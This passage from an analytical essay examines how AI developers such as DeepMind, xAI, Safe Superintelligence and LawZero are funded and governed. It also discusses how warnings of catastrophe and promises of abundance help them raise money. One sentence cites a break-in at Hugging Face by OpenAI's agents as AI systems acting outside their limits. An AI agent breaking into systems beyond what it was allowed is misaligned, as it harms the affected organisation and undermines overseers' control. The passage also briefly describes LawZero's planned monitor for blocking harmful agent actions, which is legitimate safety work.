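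The ethics board reportedly met only once with outside members, in 2015, and Musk attended. That December he became a co-chair of the newly founded OpenAI. This points to a practical problem with outside oversight of a frontier developer, because many of the people who know enough to judge its work could also compete with it.

### DeepMind's attempts to become independent

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a legal structure of their own, and one of their proposals was a nonprofit structure. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching, according to The Verge's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* investigation. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) lists a partial spinout among the other options. Google answered that independence made no sense after all the money it had put into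 DeepMind, and it ended the talks in April 2021.

Google had a reasonable point about both the money it had already spent and the money DeepMind would still need. DeepMind lost £54.3 million in 2015, when its payroll and related costs came to £44.3 million, and the company soon grew much larger. In 2019 Google's parent company, Alphabet, waived £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. Donations had not been enough for OpenAI, and an independent DeepMind could hardly have relied on them either. It would still have needed Google's money, and Google could have attached conditions to each payment.

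Google had an option between keeping full control and giving the whole laboratory away. It could have kept the profits and given outside directors a veto over a short list of uses, such as weapons. The veto would have constrained Google little as long as it meant to keep its promises, and would mainly have stopped a later management from breaking them.

Singh reports that, after the talks ended, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Executives may know more about the company than outsiders do, and they can object to a project in private, but their careers depend on the company whose decisions they review.

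Competition then brought DeepMind closer to Google's business. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. About five months after ChatGPT's success, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Hassabis in charge. He gained influence inside Google, but his laboratory also became responsible for the models in Google's main products.

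The limit on military use did not last. In 2024 TIME reported that nearly 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking Google to end its contracts with military organizations. In February 2025 Google dropped the pledge in its AI principles not to build weapons or to build surveillance tools that violate international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited global competition for leadership in AI. He may have changed his mind since 2014, as many people in the field did, but no one else with any power over Google defended the promise.

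Google did more for the scientific part of the mission. DeepMind released its predicted structures of more than 200 million proteins for free, and the work behind them won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The free structures did not compete with anything Google sold, and they brought it a great deal of prestige.

### xAI's benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. Its registered purpose was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe", according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI developers' safety practices.

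The status mainly required xAI to follow procedures. The company had to consider the interests of employees and others it dealt with, as well as those of its stockholders. The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that Nevada law also required an outsider to assess xAI's effect on society and the environment every year, and required xAI to publish a report. The law did not give the assessor power to block the company's actions.

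xAI ended the status on 9 May 2024 and did not announce the change. On 26 May it announced $6 billion of new investment. The investors may have asked for an ordinary company, or Musk may have wanted less paperwork, but there is no public evidence for either explanation.

Hardly anyone noticed the change for more than a year. In May 2025, Fortune still listed xAI as a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyers did the same that month in a court filing against OpenAI, and so did the Future of Life Institute in its comparison. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, eventually found the change in Nevada's public records, and CNBC reported it.

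The group accused xAI of using its public-benefit status for publicity and then dropping it, according to a Dailymotion video summary of CNBC's report. Experts also noted that xAI had never published an impact report. The missing report is weaker evidence than it sounds, because xAI held the status for little more than a year and would normally have owed one report at most. The secrecy is harder to excuse, because if xAI had wanted only to save paperwork, it could have said so, or at least told the lawyers who were accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission.

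MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* points out that the repeal came while Musk was in a legal dispute with OpenAI. OpenAI's legal position was different because, as a charity, it had public duties that an attorney general could enforce. xAI took money from investors who expected a return, and giving up its status did not move any charitable assets into private hands. But Musk was asking a court to hold OpenAI to a public mission in the same year that he released xAI from a much weaker one.

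Few people could have objected. Benefit corporation laws like Nevada's generally require two-thirds of stockholders to approve ending the status. Musk's exact stake at the time is not public, so it is unclear whether he needed anyone else's votes. Other stockholders who believed in the purpose could have voted no, but they had little financial reason to. Customers, the public and employees without stock had no vote.

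The Future of Life Institute writes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission. This claim is uncertain because the institute cites two press articles and a 2014 notice from Nevada's secretary of state, not the statute. Even if the claim is correct, the attorney general could hardly have enforced xAI's mission after the company lawfully gave up its benefit-corporation status.

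xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, shows how much the status might have mattered. The company powered it partly with gas turbines, and residents complained about air pollution. A benefit corporation would have had to consider that harm, and an outside assessor might have described it in a public report. The directors could still have decided that faster training was worth the pollution.

### xAI's mergers

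In March 2025 xAI bought X, Musk's social network, in a share exchange that Musk said valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion. He controlled both companies. Since xAI was by then an ordinary company, its directors could justify the deal by X's users and data alone, without considering how owning a social network would affect scientific discovery.

SpaceX bought the combined company in February 2026. The deal reportedly valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, so xAI's owners received about a fifth of the merged business. SpaceX listed on the stock market in June. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a July newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, uses the AI business's new name, SpaceXAI, when describing the business's Grok 4.5 model.

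The mergers made a separate AI mission even harder to enforce, because SpaceX stock also covers a rocket company, a satellite internet service and a social network. A stockholder who thinks SpaceXAI is careless with its models can only sell their stake in all of these businesses together, and Musk already held most of the votes in SpaceX before the merger. SpaceXAI also rents computing capacity to Anthropic for billions of dollars a month, so SpaceX can earn money from AI even if Grok does nothing to advance the mission of understanding the universe.

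### Safe Superintelligence's promise

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after helping to dismiss Sam Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross, who had led AI work at Apple, and the researcher Daniel Levy. The founders promised to build only one product, a safe superintelligence, by which they meant an AI that is more capable than people and does not endanger them. Stocktwits' *Nvidia, Alphabet Reportedly Back Ex-OpenAI Exec Ilya Sutskever’s AI Startup* quotes their claim that the business model left safety and progress "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

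Because SSI sells nothing, it has no customers to disappoint and no quarterly sales to protect when it delays a model. It could in principle discard a dangerous system after two years of work without losing any revenue. But it has to pay for everything with investors' money, so the promise leaves it fully exposed to the pressure of the next funding round.

So far investors have been generous.

| Date | Raised | Valuation | Investors include |
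|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | Sequoia, Andreessen Horowitz, DST Global |
| Spring 2025 | $2 billion | $32 billion | Greenoaks, Lightspeed, Andreessen Horowitz, Alphabet, Nvidia |
| July 2026 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

The September 2024 figures come from Reuters' *OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI in talks to be valued at $20 billion*. The $32 billion valuation comes from Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, and the $2 billion comes from *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. SSI had raised $7 billion in total by August 2026, according to *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) in the Israeli business newspaper Globes. If all these figures are right, SSI raised about $4 billion after the $32 billion round, and some of it presumably came from Nvidia.

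### Why investors accepted it

SSI had no revenue at either valuation. Reuters attributed investors' interest to Sutskever's record and the company's unusual approach. He had contributed to several advances behind modern AI, including the work that led to ChatGPT. Investors who missed OpenAI's early rounds might also see SSI as another chance.

The price also makes sense for a fund that looks for rare, enormous successes. Suppose an investor who buys at a $32 billion valuation believes that SSI has a 10% chance of being worth $1 trillion in ten years and will otherwise be worth nothing. The expected return would be about three times the investment before dilution, which matches the target of the example fund described earlier. Investors who had bought at a $5 billion valuation had already seen their shares rise about sixfold on paper within months.

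Preferred stock may also protect the investors if SSI fails. Suppose they all held it with equal rank, and another company bought SSI for $10 billion, mainly to hire its researchers. Greenoaks, which planned to invest $500 million, according to Fortune, would recover all of it, because the $7 billion that investors have put in is less than the sale price. With common stock, it would receive only its 1.6% share of the price, or $156 million. The contracts are not public, so this example assumes the usual terms.

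In 2025 Meta, a buyer of this kind, reportedly tried to acquire SSI, and Sutskever said the company would continue its own work. Gross left for Meta, and Sutskever took over as chief executive.

Alphabet and Nvidia could also sell SSI chips and computing. SSI initially relied on Google's chips, which put Google in the odd position of supplying and helping to fund a rival to its own DeepMind. Nvidia joined the spring 2025 round and announced a further investment in July 2026. According to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026), SSI said the new investment would let it increase its computing tenfold within 12 months.

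The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, wrote in 2025 that many of SSI's investors had received only limited insight into its research. Nvidia got what the companies called "rare access" before its 2026 investment, according to *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame. Nvidia's willingness to invest after seeing the research is some evidence that SSI has found something useful, but not much evidence about safety, since Nvidia profits from selling the chips whether or not the resulting system is safe.

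### Is SSI still insulated?

In November 2025 Sutskever told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that AI was returning to an "age of research", in which new ideas would matter more than adding data and computing power. He also said that SSI's plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because progress could take longer than expected and he had come to see value in letting the public experience powerful AI gradually. These are respectable reasons to release a product. But Sutskever can revise the promise, and nobody outside the company has a known right to hold him to it.

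Gavin Baker, who runs the investment firm Atreides Management, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model in August 2026. Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had access to a new model that would be the most important release of the year. He did not name the developer, but 机器之心 and others took him to mean SSI. Globes reported that investors were pressing for a product. By the autumn, no launch had been widely reported.

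Investors' impatience would be the kind of short-term commercial pressure that SSI's founders said they had avoided. But the evidence of impatience is weak, and a delayed launch would suggest that Sutskever can still resist such pressure. SSI will face a larger test when the new computing is running, because a company with ten times as many processors has far higher bills and, if it still has no sales, must return to its investors sooner.

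Little is public about who would decide at SSI. The company has named its founders, and reports give its main investors and some of its valuations. For most of its existence, its website held little more than a short mission statement and a link for job applicants. SSI has announced no trust, foundation or other body to protect its mission. Sutskever's share of the votes and the investors' protective provisions are not publicly known.

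Some of this may be public. If SSI is a Delaware corporation, anyone can order its certificate of incorporation from the state. The certificate would normally show the share classes, the order in which shareholders are paid if the company is sold, and many of the investors' vetoes, but probably not private agreements on how the founders and investors vote for directors.

### What abandoning the mission would cost

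| Developer | Who could abandon the mission | Likely cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind after 2014 | Google | Protests and some departures of researchers |
| xAI in 2024 | Musk, perhaps with other stockholders' votes | A filing, and criticism a year later |
| SSI | Sutskever, perhaps with investors' consent | Some recruits and part of his reputation |

If Google broke its promises to DeepMind, the main risk was that researchers would leave. In 2014 DeepMind was a small group of researchers whom few companies could replace, so losing them could have destroyed much of what Google had paid for. By 2025 Google had thousands of AI researchers, and it dropped its pledge on weapons despite a letter from nearly 200 of them. The founders had the most bargaining power just before the sale, and they used it to get promises rather than a body that could enforce them.

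Musk gave up almost nothing when he ended xAI's benefit status. No investor is known to have left, and within three weeks the company announced one of the largest private funding rounds of the time. A mission that its owner can drop this easily gives outsiders very little to rely on, though xAI's mission may still have described what Musk sincerely wanted when he founded the company.

SSI is the hardest to judge because safety is in its name and is its only announced goal. Researchers who could earn more elsewhere may have joined for that reason, and some might leave if SSI became an ordinary seller of chatbots. But a successful product would probably raise the value of investors' stakes. Losing Sutskever would hurt investors far more than losing the promise to focus on safe superintelligence, so they have good reason to let him keep that promise as long as they believe in his research.

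His refusal to sell SSI to Meta for a large sum and a senior job there is the best evidence that he means it, though a founder who expected SSI to be worth far more in a few years would also have refused.

### LawZero, a laboratory without investors

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on modern AI, took a different approach when he founded LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is a nonprofit, so it has no stockholders who could gain from giving up its mission. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. One planned use is to monitor AI agents by estimating the probability that an action will cause harm and blocking the action if the estimate exceeds a set limit.

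LawZero started with nearly $30 million from donors including Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute (Waters, 2025, *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*). SiliconANGLE reported that Bengio expected this to pay a staff of 15 for about 18 months. Two months later the total had passed $35 million, with a grant from the Gates Foundation (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*).

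Donors alone could not pay for the expansion Bengio wanted. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he was seeking money for a staff of more than 200, and that Canada's government had signed a letter of intent to help. Nvidia donated computing to LawZero on 27 July, the same day it announced its investment in SSI. In September Canada and Germany promised up to C$300 million, according to LawZero (2026). TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI* puts Canada's share at C$150 million and Germany's at €100 million.

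C$300 million is about $214 million at an exchange rate of C$1.40 to the US dollar. That is more than OpenAI received in donations in its first six years, but SSI has raised about 33 times as much. The C$300 million would cover roughly two days of what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI for computing. LawZero may not need as much money as frontier developers to build a system that checks other models. But if Scientist AI needs training on the same scale as those models, this funding would not be nearly enough.

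Public money also brings conditions. LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to protect its safety work from market and government pressure, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. Its largest backers are now those two governments, whose ministers justified the money partly by citing technological sovereignty and jobs. A future government could decline to renew the funding if the research did not serve those aims.

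## What promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe do for fundraising

Investors gave Safe Superintelligence billions of dollars before it had any revenue, so they were paying for a claim about the future. Sociologists who study such claims, in a field called the sociology of expectations, have found that a prediction can attract money, staff and competitors long before anyone can tell whether it is right.

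### How expectations bring in resources

Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, distinguish looking into the future from looking at it. Looking into the future of AI might mean asking whether it will cure cancer by 2035. To look at that future is to study the prediction itself, including who is making it, who is listening, and what the speaker gains. Nobody can answer the first question yet, but emails, contracts and funding rounds already provide a good deal of evidence about the speaker.

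Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. They used documents going back at least two decades, interviews with researchers, surgeons and policy specialists, and focus groups with the public. They argue that expectations vary with the age of a technology and with people's distance from the research. In biotechnology, expectations had swung between revolution and despair within about a decade, and failed promises had badly damaged the credibility of some professions and companies. A founder who promises too much may therefore lose credibility, but usually after the company has spent the money it raised.

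Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) helped define the field in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*. Beckert (2021) draws on their work in *The Firm as an Engine of Imagination* and describes how people who accept a prediction move resources, found institutions and build networks as if the predicted future were certain.

In *Imagined Futures* (2016), the German sociologist Jens Beckert offers an explanation of why investors respond to such predictions. He argues that economists underestimate how unknowable the future is when they assume that markets on the whole forecast it correctly. An insurer can calculate the odds of a house fire from thousands of past fires, but an investor has no past cases of AGI to count and has to rely on a story that seems credible. Beckert calls the result a "fictional expectation", by which he means that known facts cannot fully support it,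 not that it is a lie.

Such an expectation can move money even if it turns out to be wrong. SASE's *Author Meets Critics*, a conference summary of the book, explains that shared images of the future free people from "paralyzing doubt", so they can commit resources and coordinate. Suppose a chipmaker builds a factory because it expects AI developers to buy more chips. Investors see the factory and fund the developers, and students see the funding and study machine learning. Each gives the others a better reason to believe, although none has learned anything new about whether AGI is possible.

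Founders write business plans largely to create expectations of this kind. Beckert cites research showing that companies use them mainly to win over investors and rarely consult them afterwards. The plans often persuade by pointing to a general trend or a respected authority, and AI developers have been able to use both. OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws suggested that larger models perform better, which made the next model look like the continuation of a known trend. Safe Superintelligence could point to Sutskever's scientific record.

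### Do better stories raise more money?

A new company has few results to show, so investors judge it partly by its story. Lounsbury and Glynn (2001) proposed that stories help founders look legitimate to the people who control money, and that this legitimacy leads to wealth.

Martens, Jennings and Jennings (2007), in *Do the stories they tell get them the money they need?*, examined all the prospectuses for stock market listings in three high-technology industries from 1996 to 2000. They looked at how each company described its identity, explained its plan for exploiting an opportunity, and connected that plan to wider public discussions. Using statistical tests, they found that these features affected companies' ability to secure capital, even after allowing for factors that earlier research had emphasized.

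The study is good evidence of a link, but it cannot fully separate the effect of a good story from that of a good company. Well-run companies may write better prospectuses and also deserve more money, and statistical controls only cover what researchers can measure. Every company in the sample had also come close enough to a listing to write a prospectus, so the sample leaves out founders whose stories failed earlier. The period also includes the dot-com boom, when buyers of technology shares were unusually ready to believe what they read. That may make the results more relevant to AI, if today's investors are similarly ready to believe.

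AI developers differ most from other start-ups in the wider discussions they can connect their plans to. They can link their products to the end of disease or the survival of humanity, whereas a company that sells accounting software can link its product to a debate about office productivity.

### What founders and investors have said

In *Technology predictions*, a 2015 blog post, Altman listed experts who had wrongly dismissed space travel and nuclear energy. He ended with the "many otherwise smart people" who found the idea of superhuman machine intelligence ridiculous. In two longer posts that year, he called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Such a machine might wipe people out without being evil, he wrote, simply because it needed their resources for some other goal.

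Altman wanted governments to regulate the technology. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, and beyond a certain point they might have to work on computers cut off from any network. He also wanted generous research funding for groups that complied. He thought superhuman machines might solve many of humanity's problems, but wrote that this was "not the default case". He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially" Dario Amodei. *Sam Altman’s 2015 Blog Posts Machine Intelligence Parts 1 & 2*, a later forum post that reprints both texts, notes that Altman published them before OpenAI existed.

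Sam Altman's best-known remark on the subject dates from June 2015, in an onstage interview at a conference run by Airbnb. Business Insider's *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm* quotes him as saying that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", but that before then "there'll be great companies". The remark sounds like a joke, and people often quote it as proof of cynicism, but *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’* (Galef, 2015) also reports that when asked what he would do as president, he said he would spend perhaps $100 billion on AI safety research.

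By 2019 Altman was running OpenAI and had investors of his own. When asked how OpenAI would repay them, he said it had no revenue and no idea how it might earn any. A summary of his 2023 interview with StrictlyVC, an investment newsletter, describes his offer as a "soft promise" that once OpenAI had built a generally intelligent system, it would ask the system to find a way to generate a return. The plan had almost no detail beyond that, but Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and by October Altman was asking for far more. *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised* (Vanian, 2019) describes Microsoft's investment as "petty cash" compared with what OpenAI thought it would need.

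In his June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, promised gains in almost every area of life, from education to medicine. He dismissed the fear that AI would kill people as a misunderstanding of what software is. He compared those who warn of disaster to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. In AI, he argued, the bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to protect them from new competitors.

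That October Andreessen went further in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", listing existential risk among the ideas hostile to progress and claiming that slowing AI down will lead to deaths. His theory of the bootlegger also applies to his own firm, which makes money when young technology companies grow quickly and so gains from weak regulation, just as an established developer might gain from strict regulation.

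Amodei published his own account of abundance, "Machines of Loving Grace", in October 2024. He thought powerful AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. He explained that he usually talked about risks instead because markets would probably deliver many of the benefits anyway, while avoiding the dangers required deliberate effort, and because executives who promise wonders can sound like propagandists. But investors could still see from the essay how large the market for Anthropic's product might become.

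Altman later said less about extinction. In June 2026, when OpenAI announced its confidential filing for a stock market listing, he published a post about the company's "third phase". According to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026), he argued for spreading AI widely instead of leaving it to a handful of companies or governments. OpenAI is one of those companies, and its future shareholders also need AI to be widely used.

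### Why a warning can attract capital

Some investors put money into AI because they fear it, as Musk did with DeepMind and several early backers did with Anthropic. But most of the money has come from investors who want a return, and warnings of catastrophe can appeal to them for a different reason.

Suppose an investor thinks a laboratory has a 2% chance of building something that would make it worth $5 trillion, and that it will otherwise be worth nothing. The investor values the company at $100 billion. Its founders then warn that their technology could overpower humanity. The investor takes this as a sign that the technology would be that powerful, and doubles their estimate of the chance of success to 4%. The investor also accepts that one success in ten would end in a disaster that destroys the return, and so now values the company at $180 billion.

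In general, if *p* is the chance of success, *c* the chance that success ends in ruin, and *V* the value of a success that doesn't end in ruin, the company is worth *p* × (1 − *c*) × *V*. A warning raises the investor's estimates of both *p* and *c*. In the example *p* doubles, so the warning makes the company more attractive unless the investor puts *c* above 50%. The investor counts only the lost stake, even though a catastrophe would harm billions of people.

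A warning can lower the company's value if it frightens governments. If the investor thinks there is a 60% chance that a ban or an accident would wipe out a successful company's profits, the company is worth only $80 billion, less than before the founders spoke. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how much warnings change investors' estimates. But venture funds depend on a few very successful investments, so they have good reason to care more about a higher *p* than a modest *c*.

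A warning of catastrophe can help a company raise money only if the danger comes from the product's power. One worry about xenotransplantation was that a pig's organ might give the patient an animal disease. That risk doesn't suggest that the transplant will work better, so a company gains nothing by advertising it. But a machine that could take over the world could presumably also do a lot of office work, which would give investors a reason to fund it.

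Investors don't have to believe the warning either. Andreessen Horowitz backed Safe Superintelligence in September 2024, less than a year after Andreessen's manifesto. The start-up's name and business plan are based on the premise that superintelligence could be dangerous. An investor who sets *c* at zero can ignore that premise and still pay for the chance that Sutskever will build superintelligence.

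A promise of abundance raises *p* without raising *c*, so a company that cared only about money might be expected to make promises and leave out warnings. One possible reason to include warnings is that people trust a seller who admits a fault. Buyers expect a founder to make grand promises, but they may listen more closely to one who says the product frightens him.

### The charge that warnings are advertising

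In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, argued that many critics of technology accept the industry's claims about what its products can do and only change the predicted outcome from wonderful to terrible. He called this "criti-hype." The company gets free publicity for its claims and the critic gets an audience by opposing something that sounds enormous, while nobody checks whether the product works.

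In 2023, Anthropic predicted to investors that nobody would be able to catch the leading developers. A critic who warned of a permanent monopoly on this basis would have repeated the sales pitch to a wider audience. Checking whether the prediction was sound would have served the public better.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) explains how promises of abundance and warnings of catastrophe can last much longer than ordinary hype. If a company exaggerates what its next phone can do, buyers find out when the phone goes on sale. "Deep hype" is the promise of a transformed civilization at some vague future date, so there is no set day on which anyone can check it. For example, Altman said in September 2024 that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean early 2030 (two thousand days) or 2049 (nine thousand).

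Belsunces Gonçalves also believes that predicted dates often move to suit funding and competition, but one of his examples weakens this claim. In 2011, when DeepMind was small and had no product, its co-founder Shane Legg gave even odds of AGI by 2028, a specific prediction that people will soon be able to check.

Investors have also tried to define the promise in measurable terms. According to reports that Belsunces Gonçalves cites, Microsoft and OpenAI defined the achievement of AGI as at least $100 billion in profits. This is a poor definition of intelligence, but it is specific enough to use in a contract.

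In a cruder version of the argument about money, *Quartz* argues that Altman is "locked into promising the world" because incremental improvements to a chatbot would not justify a $500 billion valuation or the trillions of dollars the industry wants for computing. This explains the pressure to keep making promises, but not why he issued warnings before he had a valuation to defend.

Critics also worry that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In a teaser for another of his columns, printed alongside the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, Michael Hiltzik claims that fear of a future apocalypse does this "just as its promoters hope". The warnings could distract people, since a legislator can hold only so many hearings. But politicians and researchers can work on both present harms and future risks, and some measures, such as outside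 testing, help with both.

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres attribute both the promise of utopia and the fear of extinction to the ideas of seven overlapping movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL. These include transhumanism, which hopes to improve human beings through technology, and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace the movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They recommend building narrow systems for defined tasks because, they argue, nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything.

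Longtermism might matter to founders and donors because of its arithmetic. If ten trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million saves ten million lives on average. Someone who accepts this can justify spending almost any sum on AI and taking almost any business risk, provided they believe their own laboratory makes extinction less likely. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that investors can then present an extreme gamble as an ethical duty.

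This account explains Anthropic's first backers better than its later ones. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all had connections to these movements, but a sovereign fund can want shares in a fast-growing company without having a theory about the distant future. The label also covers people who disagree about nearly everything that matters for policy. Belsunces Gonçalves notes that Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, opposes regulating it, while Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky favour centralized safety measures. Gebru and Torres could reply that both camps still expect AGI to remake the world, and that this shared expectation is what brings in the money.

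The theory that warnings of catastrophe are advertising is harder to defend because many people who give them have nothing to sell. Yudkowsky responded to AI progress in 2023 with a *TIME* article calling for advanced AI development to be shut down. A company would not advertise its product by asking the government to ban it. Bengio has no shares to sell in LawZero, though his warnings do help him raise donations and public money.

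Some of the claims are also easier to check now than when Vinsel wrote. People who warn that AI systems may act outside their limits can now cite the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Anthropic now has large revenues, so its investors are no longer paying only for promises about its future. Much of the price still depends on those promises, since the offer valued Anthropic at about 16 times its annualized third-quarter sales. Vinsel's advice to check claims against working systems still applies, but in 2026 such checks support some of the warnings as well as some of the doubts.

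### Four explanations compared

Four motives could explain why people who build AI warn about it, and each would leave different traces.

| Motive | When they would warn | What the warnings would be like |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Before they need money, and even when it costs them | Much the same in private as in public |
| Marketing | Mostly around funding rounds and launches | Grand, hard to check, and milder for anyone they might scare away |
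| Recruitment | Mostly when researchers are scarce | Aimed at researchers and tied to a mission |
| Shaping regulation | When governments are considering rules | Joined to proposals that burden competitors |

The timing of the earliest warnings suggests that they were sincere. Altman published his posts before he had an AI company to finance, and Amodei read the drafts about six years before he co-founded Anthropic. In 2017, Sutskever and Brockman also wrote privately to Musk to object to his possible control over AGI, which risked losing OpenAI's main donor. They would have been unlikely to do so if they had used danger only to raise money.

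Altman says much the same about himself. When the interviewer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* suggested that he had acted out of ambition, Altman answered that he had believed in the importance of AGI before OpenAI and still did. His own account is weak evidence, but the 2015 posts support it. The June 2015 remark is less useful because he was already discussing a laboratory with Musk by then.

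The timing of later publications is weak evidence that they were meant as marketing, because Anthropic is nearly always raising money. It announced four large rounds between March 2025 and May 2026 alone, so almost anything it publishes will appear close to a funding round. "Machines of Loving Grace", for example, appeared about a month before a further investment by Amazon.

The change in the message over time fits the marketing explanation better. In 2015 Altman thought a good outcome was not the default. By 2023 OpenAI was writing that AGI could "elevate humanity by increasing abundance", and Altman has since suggested that AGI could arrive while the world "mostly goes on in mostly the same way". As OpenAI's need for capital grew, danger made up less of his message. Anthropic has also softened its language for investors. Its S-1 was much calmer than the essay Amodei had published weeks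 earlier, though legal review of the prospectus may explain some of the difference.

Altman may sincerely have changed his mind after watching hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT without disaster. Telling the two explanations apart would require his private statements from recent years, but the published emails come mostly from OpenAI's early period.

Warnings that hurt the speaker's own interests should be the best test of sincerity, but the harm is hard to establish. Amodei called for a slowdown six weeks before Anthropic offered shares to the public, and the company told investors that its safety advocacy could bring political retaliation. Speaking out therefore looked risky, but Anthropic went on to sell more shares than planned, at a higher price. Investors may have bought despite the warning, or because they took it as a sign of how powerful the next model would be, and the sale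 would look the same either way.

The most direct evidence is about recruitment. In his emails, Musk treated OpenAI's founding announcement as a way to attract talent, although the announcement relied more on public benefit than on fear. Facebook was paying one candidate $525,000 a year more than OpenAI's early salaries. If a mission persuades ten people to accept that gap, it saves $5.25 million a year.

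A company that recruits with warnings of catastrophe also hires people who will hold it to those warnings, as Jacob Coxon did when he joined the protest outside Anthropic's offices. Managers therefore have a reason to keep up the warnings even when investors would prefer silence, because a sudden change of tone could lead staff to leave.

The evidence for the theory about regulation is mixed. Altman asked for rules in 2015, when he had no AI developer to protect, although his proposal to fund the groups that complied would later have suited OpenAI well. In May 2023 he warned the US Senate about the dangers of AI and suggested licences for the most capable models. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who testified beside him, also supported regulation but said that AGI was not close "despite all of the media hype". Fear of AGI was therefore not the only reason to ask for rules.

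Licences can protect a large company even if its managers sincerely want them. Suppose a licence costs $50 million a year. Anthropic would pay less than 0.1% of its annualized sales, while LawZero's first donations of nearly $30 million would not have covered one year. A government can avoid most of this problem by requiring licences only above a certain amount of computing power. A developer's position on such a threshold is better evidence of its motives than its general enthusiasm for regulation.

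Warnings can also help a company that is behind. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. (The letter came out about eight weeks before Altman's testimony, not after it, as Belsunces Gonçalves has it.) Musk, who had donated generously to the institute, signed the letter and founded xAI the same year. He had long feared AI, so he probably believed what he signed, but a pause would also have given him time to catch up.

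One person can have all of these motives. Selection could also produce the same pattern even if nobody were cynical. Among potential founders with different opinions about AI, those who expect modest improvements would ask for modest sums, and those who expect a catastrophe whatever they do would never start a company. Those who expect AI to become enormously powerful, and think they can handle it, would ask for billions and mean what they say. *Quartz* quotes Altman's 2019 remark that the most successful people he knew "believe in themselves almost to the point of delusion". Investors who fund such people will end up with sincere founders whose beliefs happen to help them raise money.

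Selection would also explain why OpenAI's Charter and Anthropic's essays both warn of danger and conclude that the company must stay at the frontier. A founder can sincerely believe both the warning and the conclusion, but only one who accepts the conclusion has any reason to raise another round.

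## How outside capital changes decisions on safety and release

Someone has to decide whether each new model is safe enough to release, however sincere a founder's warnings are. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when a developer's commercial interests conflict with its mission. The table lists who has that power at each company, as far as public records show.

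| Developer | Who appoints directors | Who can stop a release | Who can remove the mission guardian | Who can sue over the mission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Management, the board and the Foundation's safety committee | Only the Foundation's own board | Two attorneys general, and stockholders with at least 2% of the shares |
| Anthropic | The trust elects most, and the founders elect the rest | Management and the board | Founders and employees together, as Mowshowitz reads the filing | Stockholders with at least $2 million of stock |
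| Google DeepMind | Stockholders of Alphabet, whose two founders hold about half the votes | Google's executives | It has no guardian | Nobody has a special right |
| xAI | Stockholders of SpaceX, chiefly Musk | Musk and SpaceX's managers | It has no guardian | Nobody has a special right |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Sutskever and the board | It has announced no guardian | Not public |

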